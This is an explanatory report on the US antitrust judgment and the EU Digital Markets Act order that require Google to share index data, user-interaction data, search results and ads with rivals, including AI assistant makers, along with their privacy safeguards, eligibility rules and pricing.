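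Google tried the second course in December 2025, when it sued SerpApi under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in July that Google's anti-bot system did not protect copyrighted work in the way the law requires. Much of what appears in Google's results belongs to other people, and The Next Web's *Google scraped the web to build itself* points out that Google might have to admit how much of it is unlicensed to continue the case. Google added details of its content licences in an amended complaint in August, but the judge was not persuaded.

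It is hard to treat this as settled, because the court in the Reddit case found that the systems keeping scrapers away from Reddit posts in Google's results could count as protections under the same law, even though anyone can read the posts. Both rulings came early in their cases. If scraping stays legal, Google's refusal to license its results will matter less, because rivals can get many of them elsewhere. If courts follow the Reddit ruling, access through a licence or a court order will become more valuable.

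### Who supplies the main assistants in 2026

| Assistant | Source of web results | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google's index, through FastSearch and Vertex AI | Court findings, 2025 |
| Copilot | Microsoft's Bing index | Microsoft, 2026 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own index, Web IQ, scraped Google results and other suppliers | Microsoft and Peec AI, 2026 |
| Perplexity | Its own index and scraped results | Court filings, 2025; Novaknown, 2026 |
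| Meta AI | Google's search API | Court findings, 2025 |

The entries from 2025 may be out of date, especially Meta's, since companies can change suppliers without announcing it. Microsoft says its grounding system supplies "most of the world's major AI assistants" but names only Copilot and ChatGPT, so its statement doesn't establish who supplies Claude and Grok.

The best evidence on ChatGPT comes from Rudzki's *ChatGPT built its own search index*, published by Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers. Between 21 May and 21 July 2026, the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to users' browsers labelled the source of each result. Rudzki identifies one of the four labels, "Labrador", as OpenAI's own index and the other three as scraping services. In August he found OpenAI testing a preference for its own index over scraped results in 8% of chats. His colleague Metehan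 Yesilyurt put up a test website with a billion pages, and by early September OpenAI's crawler had visited 6 million of them.

Another colleague, Malte Landwehr, chose a website that got no visitors from search and asked only ChatGPT about it on certain days. On those days, Google's reporting tool showed a jump in search activity for the site. This is good evidence that ChatGPT's answers still draw on Google, but it can't show how often. Google refused to license its results to OpenAI in 2024, but OpenAI seems to be getting some of them through the kind of intermediary that Google is now trying to stop in court.

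## What must Google share with rivals in the United States?

The US final judgment requires Google to offer its search results, search ads and two kinds of data to any Qualified Competitor, meaning a rival that meets certain conditions. Google had refused to license its search results to OpenAI in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia settled the judgment's terms on 5 December 2025, after Google and the enforcers failed to agree on a draft.

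Judge Mehta wants Google's data to help rivals build better search engines. Google's search results and ads are meant to give them something good to offer in the meantime.

| | What Google provides | How often or how long | Price | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index data | A list of the pages in its web index, with a few facts about each | Once, within 30 days of qualifying | Marginal cost | Serving users through a search engine, search ads or an AI product |
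| User-interaction data | The data behind two of its ranking models | At least twice | Marginal cost | Same as index data |
| Search results | Ranked results for each query, with some extras | Five-year licence; up to 40% of a rival's US queries in the first year, then less | No worse than any other customer's | Answering human users in the US; no training of language models |
| Search ads | Text ads for each query | Five-year licence | No worse than any other customer's | Showing ads to the person who searched |

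Marginal cost is what Google spends to produce and deliver one more copy of the data, so rivals do not help pay for building the index.

### What a rival receives

Google must share data about the web pages in its index, but not its copies of the pages. For each page, a rival gets an identifier, the web address, the times Google first saw and last crawled it, a spam score and a flag for device type, which helps the rival find pages that work well on phones. The data also shows which pages are duplicates. The rival must still visit the pages, extract the text and build an index from it. Google has shared comparable data before, with Yahoo Japan under a 2010 agreement.

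The remedies opinion calls this a "one-time snapshot". Google's draft of the judgment included the words "on a one-time basis", but the final text omits them and only sets the 30-day deadline. The omission probably changes nothing, since Mehta had explained why he rejected repeated deliveries. But he has also stressed that the judgment binds Google and his opinions only explain it, so a rival might still ask for an updated copy.

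Google must share the US user-interaction data behind GLUE, a statistical model that learns from how users respond to results, and RankEmbed, its AI ranking model. It does not have to share the models themselves, its algorithms or its ranking signals (the measures it uses to score pages). The court will decide how many deliveries to require beyond the first two, based partly on how useful the data remains after Google applies privacy protections.

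A rival chooses which queries to send to Google for syndicated results. For each query, Google returns ranked web results, spelling corrections and similar changes to the query, and whatever maps, images, videos and fact panels it already supplies to other syndication customers.

A rival can also largely decide how to present the results, which matters to chatbot makers. Google wanted to apply its usual display rules, which can require a "Powered by Google" label and forbid customers from reordering the results. The enforcers warned that this would produce "a world of Google clones". Nick Turley, OpenAI's witness, had testified that his company was not trying to recreate a page of ten blue links. Mehta allowed Google to impose only the least restrictive terms in its existing contracts.

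Judge Mehta refused to set the price of search results at marginal cost, because this could hurt companies that already sell search results and discourage new ones. Rivals instead get terms no worse than any other customer's. Google objected that it gives some customers a discount, occasionally to below marginal cost, because it expects to earn money from the ads they also take. Mehta thought a rival was unlikely to take Google's results without its ads, and he put off dealing with that case until it arises. His assumption is reasonable for a search engine, but a chatbot maker funded by subscriptions might take only the results.

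The most awkward limit for AI companies is that Google only has to answer queries from a rival's "human end users", and "synthetic queries" are not eligible. The judgment does not define a synthetic query. A search that someone types into DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, clearly comes from a human. It is less clear whether a query is eligible when a chatbot writes it, as chatbots usually do when they reword a user's question, or when it is one of fifty that an AI agent might write while planning a holiday.

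If all of these counted as synthetic, chatbots would get almost nothing from syndication. Mehta can hardly have meant that, since he rejected Google's display rules partly so that companies like OpenAI could repackage the results. A more plausible reading would allow queries that a chatbot writes to answer a person's question and exclude automated queries sent to harvest results. It is harder to say whether the agent's fifty searches should be allowed.

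The 40% cap does not apply to search ads. Google and Microsoft are the only current suppliers of these ads in the United States, so a small search engine has few other ways to earn money before it attracts its own advertisers. Rivals cannot pass Google's search results on to other companies, but those certified as competitors to Google's ad platform can pass on its search ads, because a new ad business needs good ads to attract publishers.

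### What Mehta refused to order

In his remedies opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Mehta repeatedly asked whether Google had a piece of data because of its scale, which its illegal contracts had increased. The enforcers had asked for every signal about a page that drew "in any part" on user data. Mehta compared Google's main signals to pyramids, with many layers of smaller signals underneath. If one signal near the bottom used click data, the request would have required Google to disclose every signal above it, including those that were mostly the work of its engineers.

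The judge refused to make Google share its measures of page quality because they depend largely on sources other than user data, such as PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it. He also refused to make Google share its popularity measure, because the enforcers had not shown how much that measure relied on user data. Two exhibits suggested that Google built it from visits in Chrome and links between pages, but no witness explained the measure.

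Google also does not have to share the information it gets from partners, such as sports scores, flight data and hotel availability. Rivals seem able to buy this themselves, and Microsoft had hundreds of similar partnerships by 2020. Google does not have to share ads data either, because the enforcers had not offered enough evidence that sharing it would increase competition in search ads.

The judgment does not require Google to hand over the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts, which is harder to attribute to Google's scale than a log of clicks is. Rivals can get fact panels with their syndicated results, but only the kinds Google already supplies to other customers.

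Several of these refusals were based on gaps in the evidence, so the plaintiffs might have won more with a better-prepared case. Google must tell rivals which pages exist, but not which ones it considers best.

### Can AI developers train models on what they receive?

Developers can use the index and user-interaction data for training, but not the syndicated search results.

The data licence requires rivals to use the data "for the exclusive purpose of serving users" through a search engine, search ads or an AI product. The enforcers feared that Google would take "serving" to mean that rivals could show users results but not improve their products. Mehta replied that rivals may use the data to improve algorithms or products, as long as they are trying to build something competitive in the relevant markets. The licence terms set by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia do not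 ban model training.

OpenAI could use Google's click data to train a ranking model, and probably also to train the language model behind ChatGPT. It would have a weaker case for using the data to train a model mainly meant to write code for businesses, because the judgment covers an AI product only if answering questions on a wide variety of topics is among its main functions. This limit will be hard to enforce, since developers often use the same model for general questions and for coding.

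Google argued that rivals should not use syndicated results to train language models. Mehta agreed in a footnote and added that the judgment does not permit such training, although the text of the judgment never mentions it. Google had proposed that rivals could use syndicated content only to display it to the person who searched, but Mehta adopted that rule for ads and not for search results. A developer could try to argue that the judgment therefore allows training on search results, but the footnote makes that argument unlikely to succeed. Grounding raises a different question from training, because the model only reads the results and does not permanently learn from them.

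Google's rivals may train on the index data, but it is of limited use for training because it contains no page text. Its spam scores and duplicate labels could help a developer choose which pages to crawl for training, though rivals already have their own ways of doing that. The user-interaction data is mainly useful for teaching a system to rank pages.

### Who qualifies?

A company must first count as a competitor. This covers anyone who offers a search engine, search text ads or an AI product in the United States, and anyone who might enter one of those businesses. It then has to meet four conditions:

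- It meets data security standards that the Technical Committee recommends and the enforcers approve.
- It agrees to regular security and privacy audits by the committee.
- It shows that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for search or search ads.
- It does not pose a risk to US national security.

The enforcers decide which companies qualify, after consulting the committee. Google wanted the court to decide, but Mehta instead gave it the safeguard of requiring companies to requalify every year. Google had warned that a company might get the data and then abandon its plan to compete, or sell Google's results under another name. The enforcers called annual checks "unnecessary red tape" and preferred audits, but Mehta thought an audit could come too late to prevent the harm.

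Mehta named Microsoft, OpenAI and DuckDuckGo as companies that would easily requalify. Microsoft may gain the least because it already has a large index. Mehta cited a study in which the economist Hunt Allcott and co-authors estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's desktop results that users click from 23.5% to 24.8%. In an exercise they called more speculative, they estimated that Bing's market share would change by only about one percent. The effect could be larger on phones, where Bing has 1.3% of queries and Google has 94.9%.

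But other AI developers could benefit from Google's data through Microsoft. Mehta confirmed that a rival may sell its own search results even if Google's data helped produce them. If Microsoft used the data to improve Bing, a developer that never qualified for it could benefit by buying results from Web IQ, Microsoft's search service for AI products.

Perplexity has its own index and a product that competes directly with search, so it should be able to show its plan easily. The security standards and audits may be a bigger obstacle, since they are likely to burden a small company more than a large one.

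Anthropic's eligibility is less clear. Its chatbot, Claude, fits the definition of an AI product, and Mehta named it among the chatbots people use to look things up. Competing "with" search engines through a chatbot should satisfy part of the third condition. But a company must also plan to invest, and Mehta expects companies that take syndicated results to become independent of Google by developing their own search technology, so Anthropic would probably need to show that it intends to do this. Google's investment in Anthropic does not disqualify it, because the judgment excludes only AI products that Google owns.

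A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek would probably fail to qualify on national security grounds. The judgment does not name any country or explain how to assess the risk, so the enforcers, led by the Justice Department, have a lot of discretion. They seem very unlikely to let a Chinese company have Americans' search records. They also could not easily approve a company for the less sensitive index data alone, because the judgment has only one kind of qualification.

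### What could an assistant maker build?

An assistant maker whose index can answer 80% of queries, OpenAI's initial goal, could compare Google's list with its own, remove duplicates and spam, and crawl the pages it was missing. It would gain most from obscure pages that rarely change, such as a village library's history page. If the list included that page, the company could find it, and the address may well still work in three years. Much of the difficult remaining 20% of queries depends on pages like this.

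Turley testified that the data would let OpenAI build its index faster, and DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, expected the data to be "very useful". Both companies stand to gain from the remedy, but their claims are plausible because a company cannot crawl a page it does not know exists.

The list helps much less with news, since it omits everything published after the snapshot. The crawl times help somewhat. A single timestamp does not show how often Google visits a page, but the timestamps for thousands of pages on one site give a rough idea. The company can use them to set its first crawling schedule, which it must then keep up to date without Google's help.

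A rival also has to rank the pages it finds. Google's user-interaction data could show which results people chose for queries the rival has rarely or never received, and the rival could train a ranking model on those choices. This data may be more valuable than the list of pages, but that depends on how much detail the privacy protections remove.

Syndication lets the assistant use Google's results for queries its own index cannot yet answer. Suppose the assistant receives 10 million queries a day in the United States. In the first year it could send Google up to 4 million of them, twice the 2 million that its own index cannot answer. The court will decide how quickly the cap falls over the next four years. If the cap fell to 10% while the index still missed 15% of queries, the company would need another supplier for 500,000 queries a day. A developer with no index would need another supplier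 for 60% of its queries from the start.

These figures are based on every query needing a search. Many chatbot questions do not need one, and the cap would be much looser if the court counted those too. The judgment leaves the method of counting to the court.

The company cannot simply save Google's results and turn them into an index, because Google may apply its usual restrictions on scraping and indexing. If Google finds a good page for an unusual question, the company must find the page independently or ask Google again next time. Mehta intended this limit, because he wanted syndication to help rivals compete in the short term and the data remedies to help them build an index.

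Each licence lasts five years from signing, even if the judgment expires first. A licence signed in January 2032, just before the judgment ends, would run until January 2037. Google wanted all licences to end with the judgment, but DuckDuckGo pointed out that Google could then shorten them by negotiating slowly.

The company would still depend on Google if its index remained weak when the licence ended. The judgment also would not help it with websites that admit Google's crawler but block its own. It could, however, use what it learned from the licensed data to serve people outside the United States, because Mehta removed a clause that would have prevented this. A separate EU order covers European search data. Gulf Times' *Google required to open up to AI, search engine rivals* (2026) describes that order as requiring Google to help OpenAI and other AI rivals.

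### Arguments against sharing

Google's main legal objection relies on the Microsoft case. There, the states wanted Microsoft to license the source code of its browser, Internet Explorer, to anyone for free. The courts refused, partly because this would have given away much of the value of Microsoft's intellectual property and helped competitors without proof that it would help competition. Google said sharing its search data would have the same effects.

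Mehta replied that Google's extra data was a direct product of its illegal contracts, whereas the browser code had little to do with the theory on which Microsoft lost. He had also removed most of the proprietary material from the enforcers' request. The second point seems more persuasive, because a list of web addresses is very different from a browser's source code. The comparison with browser code fits user-interaction data a little better, since Google collected some of that data fairly.

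A second objection is that sharing weakens investment. Kevin Murphy, an economist who testified for Google, argued that Google would innovate less if it had to keep giving rivals the benefits, and that rivals would innovate less if they could rely on Google's work. He thought companies often develop different and better products through work that looks like duplicated effort.

Tasneem Chipty, the enforcers' economist, accepted that free-riding was a risk but expected stronger rivals to push Google to improve. The rivals would also need to offer something different to win users and distribution. Mehta added that Google earns most of its money from search ads and "cannot afford to abandon or scale back" its investment during an AI race.

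Much of this is theory, because neither economist could point to a similar remedy in search. But Murphy's argument applied best to the enforcers' first proposal, periodic sharing for up to ten years. A single list of pages should have little effect on Google's incentives, and rivals must spend heavily before they can use it. The declining cap on syndication gives rivals another reason to invest.

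Google also feared reverse engineering, and James Allan, its expert on information retrieval, testified about how rivals might use the quality and popularity measures to imitate its ranking. Mehta did not have to decide whether Allan was right, because he had already refused to make Google share those measures. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, acknowledged that the page identifiers would reveal a "smaller amount" of proprietary information.

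Privacy is the hardest problem. Mehta accepted that user-interaction data is likely to contain highly sensitive information even after Google applies safeguards. Someone who has searched for their own address and a rare disease may be identifiable even with their name removed. Deleting unusual queries would reduce this risk, but it would also remove the queries rivals lack. One witness testified that without them, the data was "not terribly useful" for closing the gap with Google.

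The judgment requires audits and security standards, and it bans recipients from selling or passing on the data without permission from the committee or the court. These measures reduce the risk that recipients will misuse the data, but each new recipient is another possible source of a leak. The enforcers must decide how much of the data's usefulness to give up, and a cautious choice could leave rivals with little more than common queries, which they can already answer.

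Other critics think the remedies are too weak. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that the judges in the search and ad tech cases left Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons". He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government in the search case. Mehta wrote that because he had let Google keep paying for default placement, rivals would have to compete through better products and so needed the data even more.

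### Enforcement and progress so far

The Technical Committee has five members, all experts in fields such as software, AI, economics and data privacy. The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one, and those three choose the other two. Members cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months. Google pays for the committee, which may interview Google's staff, inspect its documents and study its source code.

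The committee advises and investigates, but the enforcers make most of the decisions. Google may then take its objections to the court. Mehta doubted the parties' promise to bring him only the most important disputes, and wrote that he adopted Google's right to object with "cautious optimism".

The judgment took effect in early February 2026, and the court was due to appoint the committee by then. The enforcers and the committee had until early April to draft the syndication licences and until early August to draft the data licence. User-interaction data has no fixed delivery date. The enforcers must first decide on the privacy safeguards, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place.

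Almost nine months after the order took effect, Google and the enforcers were still arguing about what it requires. Google's January request for a pause and its October complaint about the enforcers do not show whether any rival has received data.

Delay harms the sharing of user-interaction data more than it harms syndication. Google's duty to provide the data ends with the judgment in 2032, so delay leaves rivals less time to receive it, whereas a syndication licence runs for five years from whenever a rival signs it.

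## What must Google share with rivals in the European Union?

Every day, Google must supply rival search engines with anonymised records of what Europeans search for, what Google shows them and what they click. Chatbots that search the web count as search engines for this purpose. The European Commission set these terms in July 2026, after Google's first attempt to meet its duty under Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) had attracted one customer.

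### Why Google's first offer failed

On 6 March 2024, the day before the duty took effect, Google began offering a quarterly file of European search data. The file listed queries, the results people saw, the average rank of each result and the number of clicks. PPC Land describes the file's shortcomings in an account of the Commission's reasoning.

Google shared a query with rivals only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. In such a period, 80 to 90% of unique queries (counting each wording once) come from only one person, so Google's privacy rules removed 90 to 100% of unique queries and 30 to 40% of all searches. The Knight-Georgetown Institute put the losses at more than 99% and 42%. The remaining queries were common ones, which help rivals least.

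Google also released each quarter's file a quarter late, so the searches in it were three to six months old when a customer received them. A full file cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the customer's revenue, and Google did not let chatbot makers buy it. The one company that signed up bought only a sample.

In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Desfontaines mainly blames the anonymisation and writes that Google "could have done much better if they wanted to". He is a privacy engineer who once led Google's anonymisation consulting team, but the Commission was paying him to help design the replacement. The lack of customers supports his view that the data was close to useless. It is weaker evidence about Google's motives, since a company worried only about privacy might also have chosen a strict rule.

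### Which chatbots qualify

Google argued that a chatbot is a virtual assistant and not a search engine, partly because it can't take people to a particular website. The Commission replied that chatbots do provide links when users ask for them, and that the part of a chatbot that finds web pages does the same work as a search engine, since it crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks them. A chatbot with web search therefore qualifies as a search engine even if search is only one of its functions.

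The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists the other entry tests. A company must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search there for at least two years, or have raised more than €50 million if the company is less than two years old.

ChatGPT should pass, since OpenAI launched its search feature in 2024 and has declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. But an AI developer founded five years ago that added search last year seems to fail both versions of the second test, however many users it has. It would have to wait until its search service was two years old.

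Google may reject a company that is under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious cyber security or data protection risk. One sign of such a risk is a law that makes companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a law, so Google could well reject a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek if it concluded that the state controlled the company.

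Before receiving the full data, a company must also convince an independent auditor that it has proper safeguards and credible plans to develop its own search engine. A chatbot maker that planned to keep buying all its search results from Microsoft would probably fail the audit.

### What the records contain

Desfontaines explains the value of search records with one of his own sessions. He typed "grand prix", clicked nothing, and changed the query to "grand prix attack". He spent 1.5 seconds on a chess.com page and 37.8 seconds on a Reddit page, then chose a video and did not come back. Google could learn from this that some people who type "grand prix" want a chess opening, and that the Reddit page was probably more useful than the chess.com one.

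Google must share the query as the user typed it and any corrected version, along with the language, device type and approximate location. It must list the web addresses on the results page, where each one appeared, which ones the user clicked and in what order. It must also share how long the user spent on each result, in ranges instead of exact seconds. Rivals will see that an advertisement appeared and whether people clicked it, but not the advertiser's web address.

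The records show which pages Google displayed to users, so a rival can look for addresses missing from its own index and crawl those first. They do not include page text, Google's algorithms or a full list of the pages in Google's index.

Google must share data on searches that produce AI Overviews and on the first query of each conversation in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search page. For now, it does not have to share data on searches made through Gemini. The Commission considers Gemini a way into Google Search but has left the terms for later talks. Excluding Gemini leaves a large gap for AI developers, because questions to Gemini are presumably more like the ones their own products receive.

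The Commission first proposed that Google share the data daily and almost immediately. Under the final terms, Google still delivers it in daily batches, but each record must be at least seven days old. If a court issues a ruling on a Monday, rivals can't see which reports about it people clicked until the following Monday at the earliest. Each recipient can receive the data for up to five years and must delete each record after 13 months.

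### What AI developers may do with the data

Recipients may use the data only to improve search. They can use it to train a system to rank pages, correct spelling or interpret vague queries, and to decide which websites to crawl. Chatbot makers can use it to improve grounding, which bases a chatbot's answers on retrieved sources. Recipients may not train a general-purpose model on the data, use it for advertising or consumer profiling, or answer users by looking up results directly in Google's records.

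This line is easy to draw around a separate ranking model, but harder to draw when the chatbot's main model writes the search queries, as it often does. OpenAI could use the data to train a small model that turns a user's question into a good query, but training ChatGPT's underlying language model to do the same job would break the rule, even though users might not notice any difference.

### What happens to a single search

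Suppose a woman in Ghent, Belgium, types "shingles" into Google on her phone, finds nothing useful, and changes the query to "shingles hearing loss".

Google must first remove a user's account name, IP address and device identifier, and keep only the day of each search, not the exact time. This splits the user's search history into separate records. Desfontaines considers this the most important step, because a history can identify someone even when no single search does. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs with numbers in place of names, and journalists identified some users by reading all the searches made under the same number.

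Next, Google checks the query for rare terms. Software picks out full names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, then splits the rest into single words. Each detail or word must have appeared in searches by more than 50 signed-in users over 13 months. "Shingles", "hearing" and "loss" will pass easily. If she had added the name of a little-known doctor, Google would have dropped the whole record.

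The test applies to each term rather than to the whole query, so a query can pass even if nobody else has ever typed it. This is the main difference from Google's earlier method, and it cuts the loss of unique queries to between 10 and 20%. Because Google updates the list of permitted terms monthly, searches for a newly named product could be missing for weeks.

Google also removes any query longer than 95% of those in the same language. For English, the limit is between 50 and 75 characters, so her 21-character query is under it. The rule removes private documents that people paste into the search box by accident, but it also removes long, conversational questions, which puts chatbot makers at a disadvantage.

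Her record still shows that someone searched in English, on a phone, in a particular region. The regions are large, generally with 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants, but there may be few English-language phone searches around Ghent that day. Someone who knew these facts about her could look through a small group of records for hers.

K-anonymity is a way to prevent this. It requires the identifying details in each record to match at least *k* people, including the person who made it. The Commission set *k* at 1,000, up from 50 in the April draft, which might have left an attacker with only 50 people's searches to look through. If fewer than 1,000 signed-in users match on language, region and type of device that day, Google replaces the region with "Belgium". If the group is still too small, Google deletes the record. The Commission says that 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

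K-anonymity protects only those background details, not the words of the query. If someone includes an obvious clue to their identity in a query, they get little protection from the fact that 999 other people nearby used the same kind of device.

Finally, Google restores a few of the links it removed between records. Because "shingles hearing loss" contains the woman's earlier query, Google groups the two records in a "mini-session" of at most three searches. This lets a rival learn how people refine a vague query. If she looks up a bus timetable an hour later, that search stays separate.

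### Is the data anonymous?

Article 6(11) requires Google to anonymise personal data. The Commission reads this as protecting the person who searches, not the people they search for. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google must hide the searcher's identity but can leave Mbappé's name in the query. Recipients will therefore still hold some personal data and must follow the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR.

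The Commission also accepts that some risk of people being identified will remain after Google alters the data. It considers that risk too high if an attacker could reliably find a chosen person's searches, identify who made a randomly chosen search, or identify many people by fairly simple methods. Contracts are meant to address the remaining risk by requiring recipients to keep the data in a separate computing environment and forbidding them to combine it with other data or try to identify anyone. Auditors check their compliance within six months of the first delivery and then every year.

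Google argued that contracts can't make up for sharing data that can still identify people. It also said that its staff had re-identified several people under the draft rules in less than two hours. *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU*, in The Next Web, called that figure plausible. The Commission replied that Google's testing had taken at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers, and that its examples were carefully chosen worst cases.

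Both accounts could be true, since a team can prepare for weeks and then identify several people in two hours. Google did find real weaknesses, and Desfontaines says its experiments helped persuade the Commission to use larger regions and raise the threshold to 1,000. But a successful attack on the April draft is not good evidence that the same attack would work on the July version.

The Commission had two outside experts test whether an attacker could link searches by the same person. The success rate was as low as 10% for queries on similar topics, in groups of 1,000, and close to chance for unrelated queries. The second result is encouraging because profiling someone usually means linking unrelated searches. But Google found that the experts had reported a success rate of 20% for very similar queries in groups of 5,000, when the true figure was about 50%. The Commission called the mistake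 clerical.

In May, Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. Its method turned "bus from dundrum to red cow" into "dundrum to red cow", which no longer shows that the person wanted a bus. The Commission rejected the idea because rivals need the original wording to learn what people mean. Google then asked for more time to develop privacy measures, but the DMA gave the Commission only six months to finish.

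Some critics of the draft had no obvious reason to side with Google. TechRadar (2026) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik calling the draft "one of the biggest risks in Europe this year". A representative of Brave, a small search company, also thought it failed to protect users. Brave might benefit from Google's data, although the data would strengthen companies that now buy Brave's results.

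The number of objections in the Commission's public consultation is a poor guide to how many independent experts were worried. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the consultation, and at least 30 of them responded or contacted the Commission, mostly with views similar to Google's. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

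Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* considers the final safeguards much better than those in the draft, but doubts that they clearly meet the GDPR's standard for anonymity. A query made entirely of common words can still be unique. On the published evidence, large-scale identification looks unlikely, but a few people will probably remain identifiable from what they typed. The legal question is whether the EU can call such data anonymous because of the contracts that govern it.

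### Trade secrets and security

Google also argued that the order takes its intellectual property, because rivals could copy the output of its algorithms and learn to imitate them. The Commission replied that it was not asking for the algorithms, and that the DMA itself lists ranking, query, click and view data as things Google must share.

The reply is stronger on the law than on the practical concern. Search results are the output of Google's ranking system, so a model trained on enough of them will learn some of Google's ranking preferences. The Commission bans recipients from systematically replicating Google's results but encourages them to use the data to improve their own ranking, and an auditor may find it hard to tell the two apart.

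Nick Fox, a Google executive, warned that queries would be "subject to hacking" once they left Google's data centres (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The Commission requires encryption, strict limits on staff access and a log of every use. A thief who got past these measures would find separate queries without account names, which should do less harm than a theft of Google's own records.

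### What rivals pay

Google may charge for the cost of preparing, storing and delivering the data, plus a limited return on the capital it needs to do so. It generally cannot charge for collecting the data. Google had wanted a price based on the data's value, but its own estimates of that value ran as high as $20–25 billion. The Commission thought the comparisons Google used were poor, partly because the market for syndicated search results has so few sellers.

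Recipients will split the common set-up costs equally. If these came to €10 million and Google expected five customers, each would owe €2 million, whether it was a small search engine or Microsoft. Each would also pay its own connection costs and a share of the running costs. Splitting the set-up costs equally is simple, but the fee is a much heavier burden for a small company.

Google may add a profit margin when it sells to a very large company, such as one with a market value of at least €75 billion. OpenAI's valuation was far above that in 2025, so it may have to pay this margin if the Commission counts the valuations of private companies. Small and medium-sized businesses never pay it.

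### Google's role in vetting its rivals

In the EU, unlike the United States, Google makes the first decision on which rivals qualify. Wolters Kluwer calls it "wholly inappropriate" for Google to judge whether a foreign state controls a rival and poses a security risk. Governments make similar judgments when they screen foreign investments, and they can use intelligence and diplomatic channels that Google doesn't have.

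The Commission has limited Google's discretion by writing down the criteria and reviewing the application form. An independent auditor, rather than Google, checks a recipient's safeguards. These protections help, but a company that Google wrongly rejected could still lose months disputing the decision.

Wolters Kluwer also points out that cost-based pricing gives Google a reason to delay. A patent owner usually earns more by licensing to more companies, but Google will earn almost nothing from sharing its search data and will strengthen its competitors. It therefore gains by supplying the data late or making it less useful. Rivals get no temporary access while the parties settle a price, and no independent auditor has to check Google's costs, although the Commission can audit them.

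Google's past conduct makes this concern more credible. In March 2025 the Commission asked for one week of Irish search data to test Google's anonymisation. It got effective access in July, found inconsistencies, and received a new dataset in September. A higher price would give Google more reason to cooperate, but fewer rivals could afford the data. The Commission chose to keep the price affordable, so it will have to watch Google closely. Google must report every quarter how much data each privacy measure removed, which should help.

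### The appeal and progress towards January 2027

On 29 September 2026, Google asked the EU's General Court to overturn the Commission's decisions on search data and Android. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Google also requested a temporary halt to data sharing, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). It said sharing "risks serious harm" to Europeans' privacy.

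Google has a reasonable argument for a halt, because it cannot take back people's searches once other companies have seen them. But a halt lasting until the end of the appeal could leave rivals with little more than the 2024 offer for years. Without a halt, Google must comply or risk a fine of up to 10% of its annual global revenue.

Google has opened applications for the data. On its programme page, it promised licence terms from 17 September and samples from 16 November, including a free file of 1,000 rows and a paid sample of 5% of the full data. The page does not name any applicants. The Commission's timetable called for a finished dataset by November 2026 and a final price by January 2027. A rival must accept that price and pass its first audit before it gets the full data, so some may not receive it until well after January.

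### How the EU and US terms compare

The EU order gives rivals a continuing supply of search records, while the US judgment gives them a list of the pages in Google's index and lets them use Google's results in their own products. The EU data is probably more useful to an AI developer that already has a decent index, because the developer can keep learning from new searches. The US terms would give more immediate help to a developer with a weak index. A company that qualified for both could not simply merge the two datasets, since the EU records must stay in a separate computing environment.

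| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves rivals | Google, under the Commission's criteria; an independent auditor checks safeguards | The enforcers, advised by the Technical Committee |
| User-interaction data | Daily batches, at least seven days old | At least two deliveries |
| Index data | Only the addresses of results people saw | One list of the pages in Google's index |
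| Google's results and ads for use in rival products | No | Yes, under five-year licences |
| Price | Added cost plus a limited return; very large companies may pay more | Marginal cost for data; no worse than other customers' terms for results and ads |
| Training general-purpose models | Banned | Probably allowed with user-interaction data for some products; banned with search results |
| Duration | Up to five years per rival, with no end date for Google's duty | Judgment ends in 2032; syndication licences can run longer |
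| Start | January 2027, unless the court suspends it | In force since February 2026; no fixed date for user-interaction data |

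## Do limits on default payments help rival AI assistants reach users?

Limits on default payments help a rival assistant compete for individual default placements on a phone, but they don't stop Google from outbidding it. Reaching users matters because better search data does little for an assistant that few people open.

### How default payments work

Google pays for most search defaults by sharing revenue. When someone searches from Safari's address bar and clicks an ad, the advertiser pays Google, and Google passes some of the money to Apple. Google paid its partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. About half of all US searches went through the defaults that Google bought with its illegal contracts.

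Google paid companies a higher share of revenue if they set every search entry point on their Android phones to Google. A phone maker that gave one entry point to a rival could therefore earn less from all the others. Google also tied the Play Store, which Android phone makers can hardly do without, to Search and Chrome.

A chatbot without ads has little revenue to share, and the Gemini app had no ads at the time of the 2025 hearing. Besides a share of any ad and subscription revenue, Google's Gemini contract with Samsung offered a bounty for each qualifying phone that a customer activated, and a monthly payment based on how much people used Gemini.

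### What the judgment changed

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) still lets Google pay Samsung to put Gemini on the side button, but Google can't make that payment depend on Samsung also using Google Search or putting Gemini on other phones. The judgment also bars Google from tying Gemini to the Play Store or any other Google app. These rules apply to each phone separately, so a phone maker could sell two phones of the same model with different assistants.

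Google had asked for looser rules for Gemini than for Search. Its draft rules would have let it license Google Maps or YouTube only to phone makers that also took Gemini. Its lawyers argued that Gemini had no market power and that Microsoft promoted its Copilot assistant in the same way. Judge Mehta wrote that he had seen no evidence that Microsoft did so, and that the remedies were meant to help others compete, not to keep Google level with its competitors.

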